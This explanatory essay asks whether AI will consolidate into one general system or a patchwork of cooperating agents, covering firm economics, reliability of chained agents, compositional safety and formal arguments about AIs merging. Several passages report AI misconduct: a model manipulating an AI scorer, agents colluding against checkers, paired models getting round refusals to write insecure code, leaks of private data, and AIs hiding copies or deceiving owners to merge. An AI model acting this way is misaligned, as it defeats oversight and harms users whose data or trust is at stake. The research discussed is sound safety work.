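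We therefore can't tell from Coase's theory alone whether AI will break firms up or make them larger. AI may make it cheaper for firms to deal with each other, which favours trade among separate agents, and also cheaper to coordinate work within a firm, which favours absorbing those agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) stresses coordination within firms. Economists have long seen the difficulty of coordination as a limit on the size of firms, and the paper suggests that agents could reduce it enough for one firm to compete in a vast array of markets. The fall in the cost of dealings between firms will also be uneven. Klein and Wieczorek expect many business systems to stay integrated because moving a company's records elsewhere is so expensive.

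The same trade-off appears inside a single AI system. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) follows Coase in explaining why a designer who wants the parts of an AI to compete for work shouldn't make every parameter a competitor. Competition between modules uses computing power to measure demand, evaluate performance and allocate work, so a designer might choose five modules over fifty. A company that absorbs every specialist will therefore still have to decide how finely to divide the work within its system.

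### Why one general system might win

Drexler wrote in 2019 that generality was "a challenge, not a default" for AI systems. He found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all of human knowledge. Within a few years a single language model could translate, write programs, summarise documents and answer medical questions, tasks he would have expected separate services to do. The makers of general models can also see which specialised products sell well and train their next model to do the same work.

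Drexler's own example suggests why this happened. If good translation requires chemistry, history and psychology, a good translation system already knows most of what a good chemistry tutor needs. Once a developer has paid for that broad knowledge, giving the system a second job costs little, even though Drexler was right that a system could have broad knowledge and still do only one narrow job. His remark that specialised fields have little to do with one another fits human training, in which each chemist starts from the beginning, better than it fits language models.

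Training costs increase the general model's advantage. If a specialist model costs $1 million to train and does a million jobs before it becomes obsolete, each job has to recover $1 of the training cost. For a general model that costs $1 billion and does 100 billion jobs, the figure is one cent. The general model could use far more computing power on each job and still be cheaper. Large producers may also improve faster. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that agents keep learning from amounts of data that would overwhelm people, and that a firm can copy each improvement to all its agents. If this makes each additional job cheaper for the firms that already do the most, the market will tend to concentrate. In the retailer's example, a fall in the general model's price from $9 to $6 would be enough to drive the specialists out of the market, because they could not undercut that price even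 if checking were free.

Users may also prefer a system that acts as a whole. The writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people want to be at their destination, not to get good advice about which route to drive. In this argument, a tool AI gives answers that people then act on, while an agent AI acts for itself. Keeping a person in the process slows it down. If human decisions account for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make it more than twice as fast, and a competitor who removes the human can go much faster. People may eventually make the results worse, too. In chess tournaments where humans and programs played as teams, the humans at first contributed a lot, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

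Gwern's more original claim is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to try next. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, which made it about as good as a professional, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. An agent can also decline to act and just give an answer, as a tool would, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

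Events have supported Gwern's case for agents over tools, but that case doesn't show that one agent will do all the work itself. Someone who hires a builder wants to deal with one person and get a finished house, and seldom minds if the builder uses a separate electrician. Drexler also allowed for agents, provided that their tasks were bounded. He thought agents with open-ended goals of their own were unnecessary, but he may have underestimated demand for them. Plenty of people would like an AI that they could just tell to make money, and Drexler himself considered such money-maximisers a particularly difficult problem.

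*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the case for central control in more detail. It starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument both by turning local knowledge into data that a company can move and by letting headquarters process far more of it.

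They model a firm with a headquarters and N local managers, each in charge of one asset, such as a café. Headquarters can handle K of the assets at once. The number α is the share of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could get without headquarters, and λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies that value. If the managers are alike and their knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is sure to produce more when

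λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, the condition holds only if coordination makes effort about 2.5 times as valuable when headquarters can handle five cafés, but just over 1.24 times as valuable when AI lets it handle all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

The history of retail chains fits the prediction. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Single-shop retailers' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. But these changes came from databases and satellite links, long before current AI. They also concern who makes the decisions, and a headquarters that makes all of them could still rent AI systems from a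 dozen suppliers.

Coase and his successors all assumed that production requires coordination between separate parties, and asked only whether a firm or a market does it more cheaply. *Structural Dissolution* (2026) makes the more radical argument that this choice disappears if one computational system can do the coordinating. This describes what would happen if one system took over, but it gives little reason to expect that buyers would choose such a system.

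### What a general system can't easily absorb

However capable a general model becomes, it still needs permission to use other people's data. In the retailer's case, the search firm may have exclusive contracts with landlords, so the assistant would have to pay for current rent data or do without it. The same applies to hospital records, trading licences and machines. In such cases the general model takes over the reasoning, and the specialist only provides access.

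Responsibility is also hard to absorb. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that a company which uses an AI's output may later have to defend it, and that making markets cheap to use doesn't settle who is responsible when one firm's system produces the work and another's assembles it. This could favour either one general system or joined specialists. A hospital might want a single supplier to answer for everything, or it might want a diagnostic specialist whose maker accepts liability for that one task. Someone also has to bear the risks that arise between systems. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists delays, model errors, protocol failures and gaps in audit records among the problems that remain when software does the coordinating. A single supplier avoids some of these, though not model errors.

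Drexler's best surviving argument is that important work needs independent checking. Engineers ask independent reviewers to look for faults in important designs, and reviewers are most useful when they don't share the designer's blind spots. A model that checks its own report may repeat the mistakes it made in writing it. A buyer with a lot at stake therefore has a reason to pay for a second company's model, even when the first is better at every part of the job. That reason remains as models improve, unless they become so reliable that nobody bothers to check. It keeps at least two systems in business, far fewer than Drexler's comprehensive services or a patchwork of thousands would include.

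The cost of training specialists is less of an obstacle than the million-dollar example suggests, because few of them need to be trained from scratch. Shahidi and colleagues describe an industry in which some companies train their own large models, at high fixed cost, while others customise those models for particular uses, such as legal work or customer service. There can be many small companies of the second kind, but they depend on model developers, who can change the price, refuse access or start selling the same service. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether successful agent companies will have to build their own models. If they must, the market for agents will probably become as concentrated as the market for large models already is.

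Thousands of specialist agents could compete for customers while running on the same few models. Tomašev and colleagues could call this a patchwork, because the agents would have different tools, owners and skills and would buy work from one another. Someone who expected general models to absorb the specialists could also claim to be right, because almost all the intelligence would come from those few models.

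## Why a joined system's abilities and dangers are hard to infer from its parts

A company that wants to join several specialist agents can first test each one alone, but it may still badly overestimate or underestimate what they can do together.

Suppose a job has ten steps, each requiring a different skill, and the result is useless unless every step is right. A network of agents with nine of the skills does each of those steps correctly 95 per cent of the time, but it never completes the job because it lacks the tenth. If an equally reliable agent with the tenth skill joins, and errors on different steps are independent, the network succeeds 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60 per cent. Testing the new agent alone would have shown only that it could do one step. Economists call such parts complements, because each makes the others more valuable.

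This assumes that work passes from one agent to the next undamaged. Ten steps involve nine handovers, and at any of them an agent may misread a figure, lose a condition or receive a file it can't open. If each step works with probability p and each handover with probability h, the chance of success is

p¹⁰ × h⁹

If each of the ten agents succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the network succeeds about 55 per cent of the time when each handover is 99 per cent reliable, 23 per cent when it is 90 per cent reliable, and 8 per cent when it is 80 per cent reliable. Two forecasters could agree about all ten agents and disagree modestly about handovers, yet their forecasts for the network could differ almost sevenfold.

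There is a little evidence on how much gets lost in handovers. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour. After each rewrite, they asked the model ten factual questions about each original article. It got about 96 per cent right at first and under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, losing roughly 6 per cent of its remaining correct answers each time. With handovers like that, the ten-step network would succeed about a third of the time. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and changing the style of a text can easily introduce errors, so current agents that pass each other tables of figures should do much better.

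Handovers may also be easier to repair than skills. If a check catches every failed handover and the agents get one more try, a handover that works 90 per cent of the time becomes one that works 99 per cent of the time. The network's success rate then rises from 23 to 55 per cent, although no agent has improved at its own step. These figures also assume that errors are independent. If handovers are perfect and all ten agents fail on the same 5 per cent of jobs, the network succeeds 95 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when the agents' errors are independent.

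### Whether general ability would arrive suddenly

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky mentioned in passing an idea he attributed to the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman, that general AI "mostly doesn't work if you don't have all the parts" and then improves abruptly once they are in place, much as ability jumped between chimpanzees and humans. This fits Yudkowsky's own argument that ability must rise very steeply somewhere between the two species, because human brains are similar in design to chimpanzee brains and only about four times as large, yet humans are vastly more capable.

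*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky's later book, similarly suggests that any of a dozen factors could be the "missing piece" that lets one laboratory's AI far surpass the others.

The network with nine skills behaves as Cheeseman's idea predicts, but only because the job needs all ten, and many jobs need fewer. If each task requires a random selection from the ten skills, and we ignore errors for now, the share of tasks a network can do depends heavily on how many skills a task needs.

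| Skills in the network | Tasks needing one skill | Tasks needing three skills | Tasks needing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 8% | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 29% | 0% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If most work resembles the first two columns of tasks, adding the tenth skill is useful but not transformative. A network also rarely lacks a skill completely. An agent that does the tenth step correctly only half the time would already give the network a 32 per cent chance of completing the ten-step job. And if an employee already does that step as well as an agent would, adding the agent makes the job cheaper and faster rather than newly possible.

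Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score performance. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) includes a measure that credits an attacker only for completing every step of a plan. Such measures are useful, but they can make steady progress look sudden. If accuracy on each step rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the score on a ten-step task rises from 0.1 to 3 to 35 per cent. Anyone who measured single steps would have seen the improvement coming. Still, the jump is real for a customer who can't use a job that is only nine-tenths finished.

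The history of technology gives some support to the view that AI will improve gradually. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. It found no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely around AGI than in technology generally, where such jumps are extremely rare, but it considers the question open. *From AGI to ASI* attributes most recent gains in AI training efficiency to many small changes, which fits Hanson's view that useful tools need thousands of small insights. The paper also suggests that AI may bring a series of large changes to society instead of one.

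This evidence is mostly about how technologies improve, which is a different process from joining existing systems. Someone can spend years developing ten agents, then connect them in an afternoon. So joined systems will probably improve gradually on the average task, but much more abruptly on long tasks that need every part.

### How a patchwork AGI might arrive, and who would notice

Tomašev and colleagues describe three ways a patchwork AGI could arise. Skills could accumulate slowly as developers add agents to a network. The change could be sudden if people or an automated process introduced a better orchestrator, which would divide tasks more sensibly and choose the right agent and tools for each piece. A patchwork AGI could also arise without an orchestrator, if agents can find one another in public directories and borrow or buy the skills they lack.

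The second route is the most likely to surprise people, because all the agents would already exist and would have passed whatever tests their makers gave them. An orchestrator that raised the reliability of handovers from 80 to 99 per cent would raise success on the ten-step job from 8 to 55 per cent, and it could do the same for thousands of other jobs at once.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that a patchwork AGI may not arrive at a clear moment. They would recognise one when a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, over a range wide enough to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and the rate at which new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They would also look for agents forming stable clusters that exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores". A sudden improvement in problem-solving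 would worry them more if the agents were also gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

The main criterion has a flaw even for an observer who can see everything. If one agent improves until it can do a whole job alone, that job no longer counts as evidence of a patchwork, although the network can still do everything it could before. As single agents improve, the network could become more capable while fewer of its jobs count as evidence.

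Measuring a joined system is harder still when its parts come from different companies. In the retailer's case, an outside tester could buy access to the assistant, the search agent and the coding model, give each the same tasks, and compare their results with those of all three together. This is possible for products on public sale, but not for agents that firms keep to themselves. The tester also couldn't be sure that the search agent was working alone, since its maker might be passing requests to other suppliers.

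Finding clusters requires records of who communicates with whom. Each company has records of its own exchanges, and a large cloud provider may have more, but nobody has them all. Traffic volume can also mislead, since a search agent that copies millions of rents into a database would look busier than two agents designing a drug. Because agents can copy themselves, act through proxies, or disappear and start again, a stable cluster may look like a constantly changing group of agents.

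Tomašev and colleagues propose to solve much of this with a controlled market, in which every agent has a permanent identity tied to a legal owner and a tamper-proof log records its actions. Investigators could measure the signs they propose inside such a market, but no such market covers the open internet. Hammond and colleagues point out that methods for detecting group abilities may need information about deployed agents that neither outsiders nor rival developers can get. Developers could test their agents together, but they may fear revealing commercial secrets, so Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments help arrange joint tests. Until then, the most practical sign is probably the simplest one, how well publicly available agents together perform tasks that none of them can do alone.

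### How safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Dangerous abilities can combine in the same way as useful ones. Suppose the retailer has one agent that can read private customer records but can't send anything outside the company, and another that can email anybody but can't read private data. Neither can leak a customer's address alone, but the pair can if the retailer lets the first pass notes to the second. This can happen without a fault or bad motive in either agent. A supplier might ask the second agent for full details of a complaint, and the two could supply them, including the customer's address, while trying to help.

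Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved a theorem about this pattern. It represents a system by a set of abilities and a set of rules, each stating that anyone who has certain abilities can gain another. In the retailer's case, the rule is

{read, send} → leak

An agent that starts with only one of the two abilities can't use the rule, but two agents that have both between them can. Three abilities and one rule are enough to produce the problem, which can't arise if every rule has a single condition. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new, and that security specialists have known for decades that people can combine harmless permissions to gain forbidden ones. Of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from public benchmarks, 42.6 per cent contained a step that depended on several earlier steps together. This shows that such rules are common, but not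 that they often lead to dangerous results.

Spera's method is also somewhat reassuring, because given a complete list of abilities and rules, a computer can quickly work out everything that a group of agents could reach. (Spera works for an AI company and has a provisional patent on the method.) But a complete list is hard to get when the agents belong to different companies and someone can give any of them a new tool at any time.

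Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that no general method can determine whether an agent is safe if it consists of a language model and a computer on which it can run any program. Suppose the agent runs some program P and, if P ever finishes, runs a dangerous program next. Predicting whether the agent is safe requires knowing whether P finishes, and no method can determine that for every program. If memory and running time are limited, a method exists, but it can take impractically long. They add that agents which are provably safe alone can still be unsafe in a group.

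These results concern what a single method could do for every possible agent. An engineer can still build a particular agent that has no way to send messages, and rely on its being unable to send them. The first result also applies to a single agent with a computer, so it gives no reason to prefer one general system to several joined ones.

Experiments show that combined models can be more dangerous than either model alone, at least when a person arranges the combination. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Jones and colleagues paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one whose safeguards they had removed. The strong model handled the difficult but harmless parts of a task, and the weak one handled the parts that the strong model would refuse. When the task was to write code with security holes, each model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of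 the time, while a pair made of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Although the weak model lacked safeguards, tests of it alone would have suggested that it was too weak to matter.

Patil and colleagues studied leaks of private information. In one example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has records of who bought which medical products, and a third has insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. The researchers tested 119 scenarios, some with harmless questions and some with harmful ones. When the agents used only ordinary step-by-step reasoning, attackers got the sensitive answer in more than 60 per cent of the harmful cases. The researchers gave the attackers a correct plan in advance, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to a typical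 attacker's success rate.

There is much less evidence that groups of AI agents develop dangerous goals of their own. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a social network that together shift users' political views, even though each program tries only to increase engagement or remove unwanted posts. But they wrote in early 2025 that they knew of no case of advanced AI agents forming a collective agent, and of no collective agent that posed an obvious risk.

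### Shared mistakes, unclear blame and missing tests

Agents from many companies may run on the same few models, and Hammond and colleagues warn that they could then share biases, security holes and ways of failing. In the ten-step job, shared mistakes did no harm and could even help, because more jobs succeed when the failures fall on the same ones. Shared mistakes do harm when one agent is supposed to catch another's errors. Suppose each of two checkers misses one dangerous request in ten. One in a hundred will get past both if their misses are independent, but one in twenty will if the second misses half of what the first misses.

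Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

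Random choice may be the wrong comparison, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on what we assume independent models would do, and on which models and questions we include. The agreement may therefore not all come from how companies build models. Whatever the cause, a second checker is of little use when it gives the same wrong answer as the first.

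Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, estimated how many independent opinions a group of agents is worth. If there are N agents and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies of a small Llama model had a correlation of 0.70, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies barely helps, because the equivalent number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation. Agents from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues tested only fairly small open models, on questions designed to catch common misconceptions, which may have exaggerated the effect. Even so, a buyer shouldn't treat agreement among ten agents as ten independent confirmations.

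When a joined system causes harm, it may be unclear who should pay. In the retailer's case, the first agent's maker can point out that its agent never sends anything outside the company, the second agent's maker that its agent has no access to private records, and the retailer that it tested both. Hammond and colleagues explain that liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and there is little case law on what developers and users of AI agents ought to expect. Existing rules that let a victim recover the full loss from any one of several responsible parties could help, but only once a court has decided who is responsible.

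Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from corporate law, which holds a firm liable as one entity, so a victim doesn't have to identify the employee at fault. The comparison works best for a lasting group with a known owner. A network that forms for one job and then breaks up may have no assets to pay damages with and no address at which to sue it.

Tests of individual systems can also miss what those systems do together. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers tested their systems in isolation, although the systems would soon interact. Gharbawi argues in *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that benchmarks for single agents could fail to detect intelligence that emerges from a group. Software engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes how patches that pass their own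 tests can fail together, and how engineers respond by testing selected combinations. Testing every combination isn't feasible, since twenty agents can form 1,140 groups of three and over a million groups of all sizes. Each update to an agent may also make earlier results obsolete.

### The case for several systems

One general system would not necessarily be safer. A single agent that can both read private records and send emails could leak the records on its own. The retailer made a leak harder by dividing those abilities between two agents, then lost that protection by connecting them carelessly. Testing the agents separately makes the pair look safer than it is, but the pair may be no more dangerous than a general system that replaced it.

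Keeping agents separate also lets people intervene between them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate messages between agents more easily than they can interpret reasoning inside one model. They propose barriers that stop agents that run code from directly calling agents that hold data, so that every such request goes through a monitored gateway. The retailer could use such a gateway to remove names and addresses from anything the first agent passes to the second. Gharbawi adds that a distributed system can keep working when one part fails because other parts can compensate, but this holds only if those parts don't run on the model that failed.

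Agents can protect one another if they share what they know. Patil and colleagues let their agents pool their records of an attacker's questions and vote on whether to answer, refusing if any agent objected. The agents then blocked between 86 and 90 per cent of sensitive requests. With ordinary reasoning, agents built on two of the three models had blocked under 40 per cent. The voting agents also successfully answered between 66 and 70 per cent of harmless questions. Agents that worked alone and considered what the questioner might be after blocked about as many sensitive requests or slightly more, but successfully answered only 53 to 62 per cent of harmless questions. So the connections that let an attacker piece together a secret can also help agents notice the attempt.

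One AI system can reliably check another only if it resists manipulation and does not collude with the system it checks. Hammond and colleagues trained a small Llama model on documents that mentioned how people manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When it expected another AI to score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 per cent of cases, and sometimes got a score of 1,000 on a scale that went up to 10. It never tried this when it expected a human scorer. Such attempts may become more common as agents learn more about each other's weaknesses. Two agents might also collude, which would defeat any scheme that relies on one to report the other.

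Somebody has to run the gateways and logs, and whoever does gains power over every agent in the market. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a company, a government or the patchwork AGI itself could capture these controls and switch them off or use them as a weapon.

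## Formal arguments on whether AIs with different goals would become one agent

AI systems can keep different goals and still work together, as buyers and sellers do. Two systems able to design new AIs could also build a successor that pursues a compromise between their goals, hand everything over to it and shut themselves down. This would be a merger in the strict sense, and some theorists expect advanced AIs to choose it freely.

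### Why a merger might beat a deal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, put the idea to a mailing list in *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a few months before Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate. The post starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the transaction costs that Coase described, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the new company must keep its managers and staff working for the owners instead of for themselves. Economists call the expense of doing this an agency cost, and the company pays it for as long as it exists.

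Dai argued that AIs could avoid the agency cost by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and assets to it. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the AI prefers. The original AIs would need to check the successor only while building it, whereas trading partners have to keep watching each other. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

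Building a successor also prevents the AIs from breaking a deal. Suppose A would win a war against B four times in five, and the war would destroy much of what they were fighting over. They could avoid the damage by drawing lots with the same odds. But if A lost the draw, it could go to war anyway, so its chance of taking everything would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 96 per cent. B would do better to fight from the start. If they instead build a successor that gives A's goals more weight to reflect its advantage, and A shuts down, A can no longer go back on the agreement.

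Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could all adopt one combined utility function if a trusted third party checked the changes. Dai noticed that this process might stop with two groups left, since there would be no third party to check the last step.

### What the successor would maximise

The usual support for a weighted average is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. For two AIs, the successor would maximise the expected value of

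U = w_A U_A + w_B U_B

where U_A and U_B are the two utility functions and the weights w_A and w_B are fixed, never negative and add up to 1.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, derive a version of this result for an agent that makes a series of decisions on behalf of several parties. They assume that each party judges a policy by its expected utility, that the parties assign the same probabilities to events, and that the agent may choose between policies at random. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would help one party without hurting another. Under these assumptions, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities.

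This can be shown on a graph where each policy is a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. Because the agent can mix policies at random, the points fill a shape with no dents. A straight line can therefore touch any point on the outer edge without cutting into the shape, and the line's slope gives the weights.

Critch and Russell illustrate the theory with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. With equal weights, an even split scores 20 and giving one of them everything scores 15, so the robot cuts the cake in half. It gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is above two-thirds.

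The theorem describes the form of a good compromise, but it doesn't show that the parties will reach one or determine what the weights should be.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

Now suppose Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. Critch and Russell prove that a robot with fixed weights can't give both of them an expected value this high.

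They show that the weights must instead shift towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the agent has seen. If P_A and P_B are the probabilities that the parties originally gave to those observations, A's new weight is

w_A P_A / (w_A P_A + w_B P_B)

Suppose both weights start at 0.5, and an event occurs that A had given a probability of 80 per cent and B 20 per cent. A's weight becomes 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and B's falls to 0.2. A second such event would raise A's weight to about 0.94. If the second event were instead one that B had given 80 per cent and A 20 per cent, both weights would return to 0.5.

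This has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, but here it revises how much each party's goals count. The agent must also use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that party. Dai's message had proposed a simpler method, averaging the parties' beliefs and, separately, their utilities. A robot built that way would cut the cake in half whatever its colour, and Alice and Bob would each think they had lost 7 points by agreeing to it.

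Each party accepts the shifting weights beforehand because each expects to win the bet, though they can't both be right. With beliefs of 80 and 20 per cent, each expects 24 from the bet, which is still better than 20, but the loser gets no cake and would much rather have had half. Critch and Russell point out that such contracts depend on the parties being willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. This strengthens Dai's case for a merger, since AIs that no longer exist can't back out. Being unable to back out should also make AIs careful about agreeing to merge, because three surprises in a row would cut B's weight from 50 per cent to under 2 per cent.

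The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but AIs might pool their evidence first. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) suggests that several AIs, each trying to protect the people it serves, might share their models of the world and negotiate a common utility function. If sharing gave them the same probabilities, the weights would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

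### Agreeing on the split

Two AIs that accept this mathematics still have to choose the starting weights, and utility has no natural unit. If one AI multiplies all its utilities by ten, its behaviour doesn't change, but its goals count ten times as much in the sum. One remedy is to put both utility functions on a common scale, for example from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues against such scaling and for using bargaining theory to choose the compromise outcome directly.

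That theory offers more than one answer. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of computing power, B can use at most 50, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* concludes that the Nash solution may be a good Schelling point, an option that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. In this example, though, A would have reason to prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives it about 17 more units.

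Threats make the problem worse. If A could seize 40 units without a deal and B only 10, the Nash solution would give A 65 and B 35. Each AI therefore has a reason to build up its strength before bargaining, which uses up some of the expected savings from a merger.

Weights that both AIs agreed to can still produce a lopsided result. Suppose a tonne of metal is worth three points to A or two to B, and each extra tonne is worth as much as the last. A successor that weights them equally will use all the metal for A's goals. If it later discovers how to double what B gets from a tonne, it will use all the metal for B's goals instead. The robot cuts the cake in half only because each person values the second half less than the first.

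### Checking each other and the successor

Each party to a merger could cheat by holding back assets, keeping a secret copy of itself or hiding a flaw in the successor that works in its favour. Game theorists study this temptation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In one version, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two rational players get 1 each when they could have had 2.

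George Hotz, a programmer known for his work on self-driving cars, debated Yudkowsky in 2023 and came to see this game as the crux of their disagreement. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligent AIs would find a way to cooperate in a single round. Hotz was 99 per cent sure that two complex systems with limited time could not, and expected AIs to keep fighting one another.

In theory, programs can cooperate in a single-round game if they can read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs that do this. The simpler one cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it would defect against a program that behaved identically but was written differently. The other, called DupocBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none within a set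 length. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other will cooperate. The 2026 paper also puts the theory into a form that a computer can check, and reports experiments in which programs had only partial information about each other. Cooperation increased as the programs had more information.

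Hotz knew of earlier proofs of this kind, but he objected that no practical AI could prove such things about another, and that nobody in a negotiation would hand over their source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) cites some evidence for the first point. In a 2013 tournament, programs received each other's code, but the top three did not use it and played at random.

Language models can judge how another program will behave instead of proving it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, even with the strategies' names hidden. Glass held a tournament of strategies written in English, in which one player at a time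 decided whether to share a sum of money or keep it all. The winner shared only with players who would share with it, and the strategy that always kept the money came last. However, a single language model read and carried out every strategy, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another, a deception that rival AIs would have to worry about.

A large neural network is also much harder to read than a page of code. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs that read each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. Dai's proposal avoids part of this difficulty because the parties need to understand only the successor, which they can design to be readable and build where both can watch. They could also transfer their assets gradually, so neither loses much if the other cheats.

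But someone has to supply the chips and software that build the successor, and the more capable party might hide a flaw in them that the other can't find. A secret copy is even harder to rule out, since an AI that has shut down can start again from a file. Hotz's doubts are well founded for current AI systems, but they are less convincing for AIs that could redesign themselves to be easier to inspect and would gain a lot by doing so.

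### Whether the goals exist, and who controls them

The mathematics also requires each AI to have a utility function. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* doubts that future AIs will have explicit ones, in which case merging their values would be no easier than merging those of two people. Two AIs without explicit utility functions might still merge if each could isolate the part of its network that judges outcomes. They could then train a successor on a weighted average of the two judgments. But much of what a current AI agent pursues comes from its instructions. When one model negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller, the conflict is between their customers, and the models may have no lasting goals of their own to combine.

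Goals might also change under competition. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AGI that wants only to make paperclips but needs others to trust it. It rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips, its programmers and the flourishing of humanity, and makes the code easier for people to understand. When it later gets the chance to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. Miller and colleagues suggest that AGIs under strong competition might converge on nearly the same utility function, the one that best wins cooperation. They would then share goals but remain separate systems, and would have less to gain from merging. This works only if others can see at least part of an AI's utility function, so verification would still be needed.

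An AI's owner may forbid a merger. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it apparently couldn't merge with one that doesn't. Their successor couldn't both obey an owner and be free of owners. Dai saw this as a safety problem, because AIs under human control might lose out to others that could merge freely. This obstacle is also a reason to expect fewer mergers while owners remain in charge. To merge, the AIs would have to persuade or deceive their owners, as they do in the AI 2027 scenario.

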